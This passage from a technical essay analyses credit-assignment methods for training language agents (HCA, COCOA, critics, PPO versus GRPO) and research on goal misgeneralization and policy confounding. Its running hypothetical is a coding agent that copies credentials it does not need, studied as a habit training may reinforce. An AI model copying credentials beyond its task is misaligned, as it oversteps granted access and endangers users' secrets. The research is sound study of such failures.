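This hindsight ratio is above 1 if the action made y more likely, below 1 if it made y less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

In the running example, let y be success. The agent installs the package in 50 per cent of all episodes and 80 per cent of successful ones, so the ratio for installing is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The ratio for declining to install is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The agent copies the credential in half of all episodes and half of successful ones, so the ratio for copying is 1. In the variant where the copy command prompts the agent to install the package, the ratio for copying rises to 0.62/0.5 = 1.24, because the hindsight probability also reflects what an action leads the policy to do later. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for success to train language agents.

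HCA multiplies the reward by the ratio minus 1 and updates every available action, including those the agent didn't take. For a yes-or-no choice with probability p of yes, a successful episode with reward 1 pushes the logit by

$$p(1-p)\left[\left(\frac{h}{p}-1\right)-\left(\frac{1-h}{1-p}-1\right)\right]=h-p$$

Every success therefore raises the package's logit by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even if the agent managed without the package in that episode. Half of all episodes succeed, so the average increase is 0.15, the same as under REINFORCE.

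The credential's credit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in every episode, so exact hindsight ratios would remove the drift that REINFORCE allows. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) likewise describes HCA as neither reinforcing nor discouraging actions that have no effect.

The hindsight probability must depend on what happened before the action. In the directory-listing example, the agent copies the credential in 61 per cent of successful episodes overall. It copies with probability 0.8 after a listing and 0.2 without one, whether or not the episode succeeds. A hindsight model that did not condition on the listing would use 0.61 in both cases. The ratio for copying would then be 0.76 after a listing and 3.0 without one, although both should be 1.

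Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that uses the total return Z and updates only the action the agent took:

$$\hat A=\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right)Z$$

In a successful episode, this gives +0.375 for installing the package and −1.5 for declining. Averaging over successes and failures gives the true advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. But the derivation assumes that every return is possible after every action, which is false when success requires a key. If success had probability 0.8 with the package and 0 without it, declining would never appear in a successful episode. Its estimated advantage would then be 0 instead of −0.4, and the average update towards installing would be half as large as it should be.

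### When the later state records the action

HCA's main version conditions on the state the agent later reaches, not directly on success. In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues object that a detailed state often reveals what the agent did. In Key-to-Door, for example, the state includes whether the agent has the key, so the hindsight probability of having taken the key is 1 or 0 given any later state. HCA then credits or blames taking the key for every apple.

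The state-based estimator is provably identical to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. In that case, the hindsight probability is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, so the ratio minus 1 is 1/π − 1 for the action taken and −1 for each alternative. The estimator multiplies the gradient of each action's probability by these values and adds up the results. Because the gradients of all the probabilities sum to zero, the total is ∇π/π for the action taken. This is the gradient of its log-probability, which REINFORCE multiplies by the reward.

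Language agents clearly have this problem because their history contains every command they have written. Given the full history at the end of an episode, h is 1 if the agent copied the credential and 0 if it did not. The push h − p is therefore +0.5 or −0.5 after a success, the same as under REINFORCE without a baseline. Removing old commands from the context might not help if the copied file remains on the disk.

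The remedy of Meulemans and colleagues, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the rewarding outcome u and leaves out other details of the state. The contribution coefficient of an action is

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)}-1$$

The coefficient measures how much more or less likely the reward is after a given action than when the policy samples its action as usual. With success as the outcome, the coefficient is +0.6 for installing the package and 0 for copying the credential. The table shows how much one successful episode pushes each logit. Failed episodes earn no reward, so they don't push the logits under any of these methods.

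| Method | Package installed | Package not installed | Credential copied | Credential not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| HCA, given the full final history | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| COCOA, given only success | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with exact coefficients, any description of the outcome that fully predicts the reward gives the right gradient on average. In a simplified case with one final reward and one early choice, they also prove that using a less detailed description never increases the variance. The reward itself is the least detailed description that works, but even it can be too detailed. If the reward depended on a program's running time, it might differ in every episode and could again identify the actions that led to it.

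COCOA's coefficients compare average chances, as an experiment that forced each action would. Despite its name, the method doesn't replay an episode with a different action while holding outside events fixed. Meulemans and colleagues leave that stricter kind of counterfactual to future work.

### COCOA on the key-to-door task

Meulemans and colleagues simplified Key-to-Door to a straight track. The agent can take the key only at the first step, then passes apples of varying value before reaching a door with treasure behind it. In the main experiment, the door was 100 steps from the key. They measured the fraction of treasure the agent collected, which also indicates how often it took the key, since it cannot reach the treasure without the key. The environment was small enough for them to calculate the true gradient and the exact coefficients.

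With exact coefficients, COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, as fast as a method that used the exact value of every action. REINFORCE and both versions of HCA did not learn to take the key consistently in the available episodes. HCA's state-based version was noisy, and its return-based version was biased even with exact hindsight probabilities.

Meulemans and colleagues then had neural networks learn the coefficients and values from experience, running each method with 30 random seeds. COCOA still needed fewer episodes to learn than every alternative, including REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a method that learned action values. When they moved the door further from the key, the other methods collected less treasure in a fixed number of episodes, while COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable.

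COCOA outperformed learned action values largely because of how it handled the apples. An action-value model has to predict the apples and the treasure together, while COCOA can learn that the key has no effect on the apples and give it a coefficient of 0 for them. When Meulemans and colleagues made the treasure worth the same as one type of apple, the version that identified outcomes by reward alone did noticeably worse, but a version that learned to recognise the rewarding object avoided this problem.

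A coding agent that receives one reward at the end has no distracting rewards like the apples in Key-to-Door. COCOA's exact coefficient for an action is then the action's advantage divided by the current chance of success, which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the package. Calculating it requires the same knowledge that a perfect critic has, so COCOA may have a smaller lead over a good critic here than in Key-to-Door. Its gain over REINFORCE would also vary between actions. With a baseline of 0.5, REINFORCE gives the package's push in one episode a standard deviation of 0.20, which exact COCOA coefficients reduce only to 0.15. They reduce the credential's from 0.25 to zero.

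### Learning the hindsight probabilities

Computing these advantages requires h, which agents have to learn. The usual method is to train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the situation and the outcome. If the classifier learns only from the current batch, the method removes none of the noise. In the earlier group of eight attempts, three of the four successes included the copy. A classifier fitted to that group gives h = 0.75, so each success pushes the logit for copying by 0.25, for a total of 1. REINFORCE without a baseline gives the same total, from three pushes of +0.5 and one of −0.5.

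The classifier can reduce the noise only by combining evidence from many batches or similar situations. But h depends on the policy, which changes during training, so the classifier's estimates can lag behind. Suppose the probability of copying has drifted to 0.6 while the classifier still predicts 0.5. Each success then pushes the logit by −0.1, although copying has no effect. The lag also slows useful learning. If the classifier still predicts 0.8 for installing the package when the policy already installs it 80 per cent of the time, the push is zero until the classifier catches up.

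Schubert tested hindsight credit assignment (HCA) on three small tasks: Shortcut and Delayed Effect, both designed by Harutyunyan and colleagues, and a simplified game of Pong. With exact hindsight probabilities, HCA significantly outperformed ordinary time-based credit on all three. When a classifier learned the probabilities instead, its estimates lagged behind the changing policy. Training the classifier on extra episodes from a different policy could make the estimates worse. Giving it the current policy's probabilities as a starting point, as Alipov and colleagues had proposed, helped it keep up. Meulemans and colleagues also gave their classifier these probabilities and proved that doing so leaves the correct answer unchanged.

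When Schubert added noise variables to the states, a version of HCA that used a known causal graph to ignore them always did better than ordinary HCA, and it also beat time-based credit on several tasks. Nobody can supply such a graph in advance for a coding agent, so the classifier would have to learn which parts of a long history matter.

### Keys that always matter

In both key-to-door environments, better credit assignment made agents take a useful key sooner and more reliably. The experiments do not show whether it would stop agents from taking useless keys, because the key in these environments always opens the door. The information task had no useless objects either, since all three revealed something the agent needed. Hung and colleagues also tested a task with two keys, where the right key reduced a later loss from 20 points to 1 and the other reduced it to 10, so even the worse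 key was better than none.

Trace-Back comes closer, since nothing the agent does after its second move affects the return. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned the first two moves, not whether they developed habits in the other 18 moves.

Adding a second key that opened nothing would provide a direct test. With exact coefficients, COCOA would give no credit for taking that key in any episode, while under REINFORCE the probability of taking it would drift. TVT could reward taking it if the agent recalled that key when predicting the reward at the door.

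## Experiments on unneeded collecting and learned shortcuts

Other experiments do include keys that open nothing. In one of them, the agent met such keys only after training and collected them anyway.

A trained agent may copy a credential it doesn't need because of an error in credit assignment, in which training credited the copy even though it had no effect. The same behaviour can also arise without such an error. Credentials may have been useful in every training task, so that training was right to reinforce copying, and the agent now copies them in tasks where they have no use. Or the agent may rely on a cue that showed during training when a credential was needed, but no longer does.

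### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes, which the agent never saw during training, had the reverse ratio. The researchers trained the agent using PPO, with λ = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.999.

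In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and plot a much lower average reward in the test mazes, but they don't count the surplus keys. The drop in reward is a poor measure of over-collecting because the number of chests the agent could open may also have differed.

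An agent can learn this habit even when credit is assigned correctly. With K keys and C chests, it can open at most min(K, C) chests. In training, K was always smaller than C, so every key let the agent open one more chest, and a perfect estimate of the advantage would have favoured collecting all of them. In the test mazes, any key after the first C is worthless. No training maze contained a surplus key, so no estimator could have assigned credit for collecting one. The network had learned from keys that always helped, and it treated surplus keys the same way. A coding agent could acquire a similar habit if every credential it found in training opened a service it needed.

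The critic's value estimates also don't necessarily match the policy's behavior. In CoinRun, another game in the same paper, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic predicted the highest reward beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Yet when the agent could pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, leaving the area where the critic's predicted reward was highest.

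### How many levels need surplus keys

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar game and varied how often surplus keys appeared in training. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and surplus-key levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agents, again trained with PPO and GAE, performed poorly on surplus-key levels until these made up about 10 per cent of training. The estimator stayed the same, so the improvement came from the mix of levels.

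Rare surplus-key levels have little influence on training because a useless detour only delays the reward. With the discount factor that Langosco and colleagues used, opening a chest 50 steps later reduces its value by about 5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of levels have surplus keys, such a detour lowers the average return per training level by 0.0005 of a chest's value, so the update that discourages it is tiny. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that fails only in a share α of levels loses at most α on average. Training that ends within α of the best possible average can therefore leave the habit in place.

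They also tested methods that train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. When they calculated the best reward exactly, the most flexible of these methods prevented the failure at every non-zero share of surplus-key levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. When the method estimated the best reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in this game. Chests are scarce in surplus-key levels, so the agent rarely scored high by chance, and the estimates were too low.

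In CoinRun, varying fewer levels was enough: Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find it anywhere.

### Shortcuts that depend on a usual path

In CoinRun, the experimenters created a reliable correlation between the coin and the end of the level. An agent can also create such a correlation itself by always taking the same route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in three small grid worlds.

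In the first, Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later choose the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal and -1 for the wrong one. At first the agent has to remember the signal. But if it learns to take the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, and the policy can then ignore the signal without losing any reward. For the test, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO could then no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

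The formal definition compares what the policy usually encounters with what it could encounter. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses, such as its location. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. The right side covers every state with the same Φ(s), including those the policy never visits. At the green goal, the left side is 1 because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be 1 or −1.

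The other two environments work similarly. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and carries it to a door at the other end. It always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to rely on its location instead of remembering the key. When an episode starts near the door, the agent acts as if it had the key, even though it doesn't. In Diversion, the agent always walks along the top row of a grid and learns to ignore the input that shows which row it is in. It fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row. That input is visible at every step, so the problem can also occur in tasks that don't require memory.

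The cue can even be irrelevant to the task. If an agent always follows the same route at the same speed, it can work out its position from a clock. Suau and colleagues cite 2020 work by Xingyou Song and colleagues, who found that game-playing agents may use the game timer or background clouds to choose their actions.

In all three environments, PPO's average return on the altered version rose early in training, then fell as the policy settled on one route. The paper plots returns averaged over ten runs but doesn't give the numbers. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of older policies, continued to do well on both versions when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored 10,000, its performance on the altered Frozen T-Maze declined too. Replacing 20 per cent of actions with random ones prevented PPO's decline in Frozen T-Maze, but random noise was not enough in Key2Door.

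Suau and colleagues also changed the remembered signal in Frozen T-Maze while leaving the other inputs as they were, and found that the policy trained with PPO did not respond to the change. Correct credit would not prevent this, because going to the green goal on the upper route does earn the reward. Once the agent never arrives there after a purple signal, its episodes contain no evidence that the signal matters. Unlike situations with surplus keys, such arrivals did occur early in training, before the agent's habits eliminated them.

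### Advantages and raw returns

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that training on advantages weakens such shortcuts compared with training on raw returns. The argument uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Suppose the value estimate depends only on location, so that at the cell next to the door it averages over arrivals with and without the key. The advantage is then

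$$A_\Phi(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

Here P is how often this state and action occur together at that location, and Q̃ is the average value of all the other combinations. For a given difference in value, a common combination gets a smaller advantage than a rare one.

The table gives Suau's figures for moving right from the last cell, towards the door. The raw value of this action is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

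| Probability of the best action | Share of arrivals with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | +0.006 | −0.994 |

In the last row, almost every arrival includes the key, so a batch will rarely contain the informative failures without it, and their large negative advantage rarely affects the update. More importantly, the advantage for arrivals with the key is close to zero, so the many routine successes barely change the policy.

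As Suau acknowledges, this would make no difference if updates followed the exact gradient, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The benefit has to come from how updates vary in finite batches. In the last row, moving left with the key has a raw value of 0.950 and an advantage of −0.044. If one logit controls the choice, raw values push it towards moving right by 0.1 on nine visits in ten, and away by 0.855 on the tenth. Advantages push it towards moving right every time, by 0.0006 on the nine visits and 0.04 on the tenth. The average is 0.0045 either way, but the standard deviation is about 25 times as large with raw values. A batch in which the agent only moves right therefore makes the policy trained on raw values much more certain of that move. Since the network shares parameters between situations, that policy may also become more likely to move right without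 the key. This resembles the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

Suau trained agents with PPO and REINFORCE in the same three environments, averaging ten runs. Agents trained on advantages did well on both the original and the altered versions, while those trained on raw values did poorly on the altered ones. Suau reports these results, too, only as plots. Suau then compared each Key2Door policy's action probabilities with and without the key after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps. Having the key changed these probabilities more in the policies trained on advantages. In Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on raw values settled on one route for each signal, but those trained on advantages kept using several. Training on advantages may therefore help partly by keeping routes varied, so that location never becomes a reliable substitute for the signal.

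Larger batches improved the agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments had used advantages and still failed. Suau attributes this to the way most PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In Key2Door, PPO failed on the altered version with this step and succeeded without it. The division keeps updates from fading as the policy masters the task, because it enlarges advantages that have become small. It doesn't change their relative sizes within a batch.

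GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also slows this fading. Suau tested neither GRPO nor a language model, so it is unknown whether the slower fading encourages shortcuts in language models.

The theoretical argument also assumes that Q comes at least partly from actual outcomes and reflects the full state. Suau notes that the theorem no longer holds in its current form if Q is also estimated by a network that lacks some of the relevant information. Bootstrapping from a critic whose only input is whether the agent has the credential creates this problem. The experiments are also narrow. Both papers share a lead author and use environments designed to produce shortcuts, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments. Training on advantages does not prevent every unneeded habit, since the agents that over-collected keys were also trained this way.

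### Telling the faults apart

Credit for a useless action is easiest to isolate when the agent has only one decision and the task never changes. In the two-action test by Chung and colleagues, some policies settled on an action that earned nothing. They had no cue to misread and no new situation to generalise to, so the updates caused the failure. In the keys and chests experiment, every key was useful in training, so it isolates correct credit that the policy applies too widely. Frozen T-Maze isolates reliance on the wrong cue, because changing only the signal shows that the policy ignores it.

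The same checks could distinguish between explanations for why an agent copies credentials. Researchers could restart training tasks just before the copy and force or block it. If the success rate is the same either way but copying has become more common during training, training has reinforced a useless action, whether through drift, a biased critic or updates meant for other actions. If copying helps in the training tasks but not in new ones, the agent has generalised too widely. If copying helps only in tasks that use a remote service, researchers could change only whether a task uses one and see whether the agent still copies.

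Some cases fit more than one description. The CoinRun agent generalised "run to the end" too widely, and it also relied on the end of the level instead of the coin. If a different estimator reduces a habit, that alone doesn't show that the habit began with credit for a useless action. In Suau's experiments, switching from raw values to advantages made agents attend more to the key, even though both give the same update on average.

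## How accurate critics are in language-model training

A critic's accuracy matters most when λ is below 1, because its errors can then bias the credit for early actions instead of only adding noise.

The most direct way to check a critic's estimate is to stop an episode partway, let the model finish it many times from that point, and average the rewards. With 256 re-runs and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard error of this average is at most about 0.03, so researchers can treat it as the true value.

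Explained variance (EV) is much cheaper, because it needs only the episodes that training has already produced:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic predicts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the critic does no better than a constant, and a negative score means that subtracting its predictions from the outcomes adds noise.

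Even a perfect critic scores well below 1 early in an episode. In the running example, the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.2 once the agent has decided whether to install the package. Those two values have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the rewards, so a perfect critic scores 0.36. The remaining variance in the rewards comes from luck in later steps. The same critic scores 1 if researchers compare its predictions with rewards averaged over re-runs instead of single outcomes.

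A ranking test measures more directly whether the critic can compare actions. Researchers sample several possible next steps from the same point, estimate the value of each with re-runs, and check whether the critic predicts the highest value for the best one.

### Tests on mathematics problems

Kazemnejad and colleagues applied all of these measures to critics from PPO training. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on competition math problems (MATH) and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The accuracy and ranking results below come from the larger model on MATH.

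A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the average of 256 re-runs. The share of correct predictions started low and rose gradually to about 65 per cent. The critic often made large errors, giving high predictions at points from which the model almost never succeeded and low predictions at points from which it nearly always did.

In the ranking test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. The critic stayed close to that rate for most of training and improved only slightly.

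Across the tasks, the critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 when measured against re-run averages, so they were well trained by that standard.

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with nine re-runs from each step. Its estimates were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy at picking the best of the five steps was consistently high, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect. Nine re-runs can't give an average within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. VinePPO could score so well only because the outcome was nearly certain at most steps, which should have made the critic's task easier too.

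VinePPO changed how PPO estimates value and kept its other settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of better value estimates. On MATH, the smaller model trained with VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. The larger model needed about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the time.

### How a critic can predict well and rank badly

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an average success rate of 0.8, and half are hard, with an average of 0.2. On every task, the agent takes a certain setup action half the time. Its chance of success is 0.1 above the task's average if it takes the action and 0.1 below if it doesn't. The table compares a perfect critic with one whose predictions depend on the task but not on the action.

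| Critic | EV against re-run averages | EV against single outcomes | Effect credited to the action at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the task | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The task-only critic has no information about the action, but it scores 0.90 on one measure and almost matches the perfect critic on the other. Most of the variation in outcomes comes from task difficulty, which is easier to learn than the effect of a single step.

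A critic with a high explained variance (EV) can also make errors larger than most steps' effects. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, an EV of 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18.

Pan and colleagues compute explained variance separately for each task, over several attempts at it. This removes the advantage of recognising the task, and the task-only critic would score zero. They write the score in terms of the variance of the critic's errors, P_A, the variance of the true values, P_B, and the remaining luck, N:

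$$\mathrm{EV}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+N}$$

The score's sign therefore shows whether the critic is a less noisy baseline than the group's mean reward. The EVPO method uses the critic when the score is positive and the group mean otherwise.

Bootstrapping from a critic can be unsafe even when its EV is positive. The earlier critic, whose only input was whether the agent had the credential, has an EV of 0.23. EVPO would keep this critic, which is right at λ = 1, the setting for which Pan and colleagues derive their rule. But at λ = 0, this critic gave the useless copy a large false effect.

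The score also depends on what researchers compare the predictions with. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems. When they set λ = 0.99 in the critic's training targets, the critic's explained variance against those targets rose quickly to nearly 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. In long answers, those targets consisted largely of the critic's own later predictions. Training the critic on actual outcomes made the policy's training more stable and the score meaningful. The critic had also predicted values outside 0 to 1, the possible range for a success rate, and restricting its output to that range helped too.

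### Errors early and late in an answer

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic's average error grew as a solution went on, while the error of the estimates from VinePPO's re-runs shrank. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps vary more. Training used 64 attempts at each problem, which gave the critic many chances to memorise how often the model solved it.

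Small critic errors near the start of an episode are weaker evidence than they seem that the critic can evaluate early setup actions. The true value at that point is usually still close to the problem's average success rate, so a critic that has memorised this rate will make small errors even if it can't distinguish a good first step from a bad one.

When λ is below 1, an early action's credit also includes errors from the critic's later predictions, which are larger. These errors bias the credit if they differ systematically between episodes with the action and episodes without it.

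A critic may also have less opportunity to memorise in agent training. Yang and colleagues trained their terminal agent T1 for three epochs, with one attempt at each task per epoch, so the critic learned from about three attempts at each task instead of 64.

### Training the critic first

A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new output layer that produces a number. Because this layer is untrained, the critic's first predictions are close to arbitrary. When Pan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 training steps. During that time, the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable.

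They tried two remedies on Sokoban and on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. One replaced the critic's predictions with the batch mean for the first 50 or 25 steps. The other trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update. Both made learning faster and steadier, which supports the view that poor early predictions were holding the policy back. They also added random noise to a trained critic's output on FrozenLake, and performance fell as the noise increased.

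EVPO automatically chooses between the critic and the group mean. Its best success rate on Sokoban was 60 per cent, against 31 per cent for PPO. The gains were smaller on FrozenLake (68 against 61 per cent), on the simulated shopping site WebShop (30 against 25) and on mathematics (42 against 37). Each figure is the best validation score of a run, based on 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

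Yuan and colleagues also pretrained their critic to reduce its initial error. But Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from this on their set of 1,460 problems, where training ran for 1,500 iterations, long enough for the critic to catch up. They still trained the critic alone for the first 15 iterations in their larger experiments.

### Critics with hidden information

Training can also give the critic information that the policy never receives. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested this with a four-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. The critic received the correct answer for a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, and the solved grid for Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn. For questions about the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic received the model's three other attempts at the same question and their rewards.

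Giving the critic extra information raised explained variance in every environment, and the policies also earned more reward. Both gains were largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution to judge a half-filled grid, while a critic with the solved grid only has to compare the two. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. They averaged each result over two or three training runs.

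For a coding agent, the hidden tests could serve the same purpose as the solved grid. A critic given these tests could learn that they require the package and never use the credential. But a critic can apply the tests most easily once the agent has done most of the work, which may be too late in the episode to improve credit for setup actions.

A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answers on their small problem set, explained variance and training reward both improved, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. On a set of about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answers also improved accuracy on new problems. On open-ended prompts, where a second model graded the responses against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance but not the reward.

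Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a baseline that mixes an ordinary critic's prediction with the mean reward of the other attempts. They started the critic's weight at zero and repeatedly adjusted it so that the mixture best predicted recent outcomes. The weight settled highest on Sudoku, although training with the ordinary critic alone had gone worst there. They suspect that the critic's predictions became useful later, but that its early errors had already set the policy back.

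A high weight doesn't show that the critic can distinguish between steps. At a success rate of 0.5, the mean of three other attempts has a standard error of 0.29. A critic that predicted the task's exact success rate at every step would predict outcomes better than that mean, and would eventually get all the weight.

A small experiment on the reasoning puzzles is more suggestive. Lowering λ from 1 to about 0.99989 reduced the outcome's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer to 40 per cent. The reward improved with both the ordinary and the better-informed critic, so the critics were accurate enough for some bootstrapping to do more good than harm.

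### Critics for long agent episodes

Before training T1, a 122-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues trained its critic for one epoch on a separate set of about 14,600 terminal tasks. In the main run, the critic's explained variance on long terminal episodes never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this preparation, explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. It started at −33.6, so the critic's errors had about 35 times the variance of the rewards.

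The two runs also used different rewards and tasks, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. The earlier run used a reward of 0 or 1, while the main run used the number of checks the agent passed, divided by 20. Tasks had a median of 4 checks and a maximum of about 35. A critic could therefore explain some of the variance just by estimating the number of checks from the task description.

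In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues doubled the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They point out that a critic can only learn to predict the reward it is given. If hard tasks almost always score zero, predicting those zeros more accurately gives no information about partial progress. T1 also used λ = 1, so its critic served only as a baseline.

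In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined where a critic's predictions change, using 2,048 episodes of about eight turns each from the training of one search agent. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's predictions. Their plots of two episodes show fairly stable predictions within turns and larger jumps between them, as expected if the critic responds to new search results.

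The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction that rose steadily through eight equal turns, without responding to any search result, would have 98 per cent of its variation between turns. A jump in the prediction also does not show that the change was in the right direction or of the right size.

These agent results show how well critics predict outcomes and where their predictions change, but not how well critics rank alternative commands from the same point. It is therefore unclear whether critics rank alternatives at near-chance accuracy in long agent episodes, as they did in mathematics.

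A ranking test for agents would take a lot of computation. Researchers can re-run a mathematics solution just by giving the partial text back to the model, but re-running a terminal agent also requires an exact copy of the machine. Comparing five commands with 256 re-runs each would take 1,280 partial episodes for a single decision. T1's training batches contained 512 episodes, and according to Yang and colleagues, one batch took hundreds of sandbox-hours.

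Large effects take far fewer re-runs to detect than small ones. Ten re-runs with the package and ten without it would usually be enough to detect its 60-point effect on success. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 800 re-runs for each option, and showing that copying the credential has an effect smaller than five points would take at least as many.

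## Training runs that compare estimators on agent tasks

Re-running episodes to test single commands takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually train agents with different estimators and compare how many tasks they complete. Success rates are of little use for detecting incidental actions, which by definition don't change the chance of success. For example, an agent that copies every credential it finds can score as well as one that copies none. None of the main results below counts unneeded or acquisitive actions, although one paper reports how many turns its agents took. The results do show how much an estimator's noise and bias lower an agent's overall success rate.

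### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All runs used the same policy update rule, so the methods differed mainly in how they calculated advantages. The tasks were two simulated control problems (Pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah), mathematics problems with a three-billion-parameter model, and terminal tasks with a four-billion-parameter model. Every task gave a reward only at the end.

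The table shows the terminal agents' scores after 200 updates, as percentages averaged over Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. The model scored 18.0 before training. With a larger κ, PPO gives more weight to the actual outcome and less to the critic's later predictions.

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, κ = 0.5 | PPO, κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
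| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at a batch size of 2,048. This fits the view that GRPO's credit is noisy but roughly correct on average, because a larger batch reduces noise but not bias. The pattern was the same in the mathematics runs, where the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 episodes per update, while GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. At 1,024, GRPO beat the version that relied most on its critic (κ = 0.1) by 2 points.

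The small standard errors understate the uncertainty in the terminal results. Each score comes from a single training run, and the standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points measure only the variation between repeated tests of the same trained model. PPO's critic also received the hidden grading tests, which GRPO had no way to use. In mathematics, giving the critic the answers changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but Wei and colleagues did not repeat this check on terminal tasks.

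PPO's lead also doesn't show that its critic identified the useful steps. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the κ = 1.5 version at every batch size. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline that reduces noise, so noise reduction alone was enough to produce nearly all of the κ = 1.5 version's gains. The terminal runs did not include λ = 1.

### Why longer episodes need larger batches

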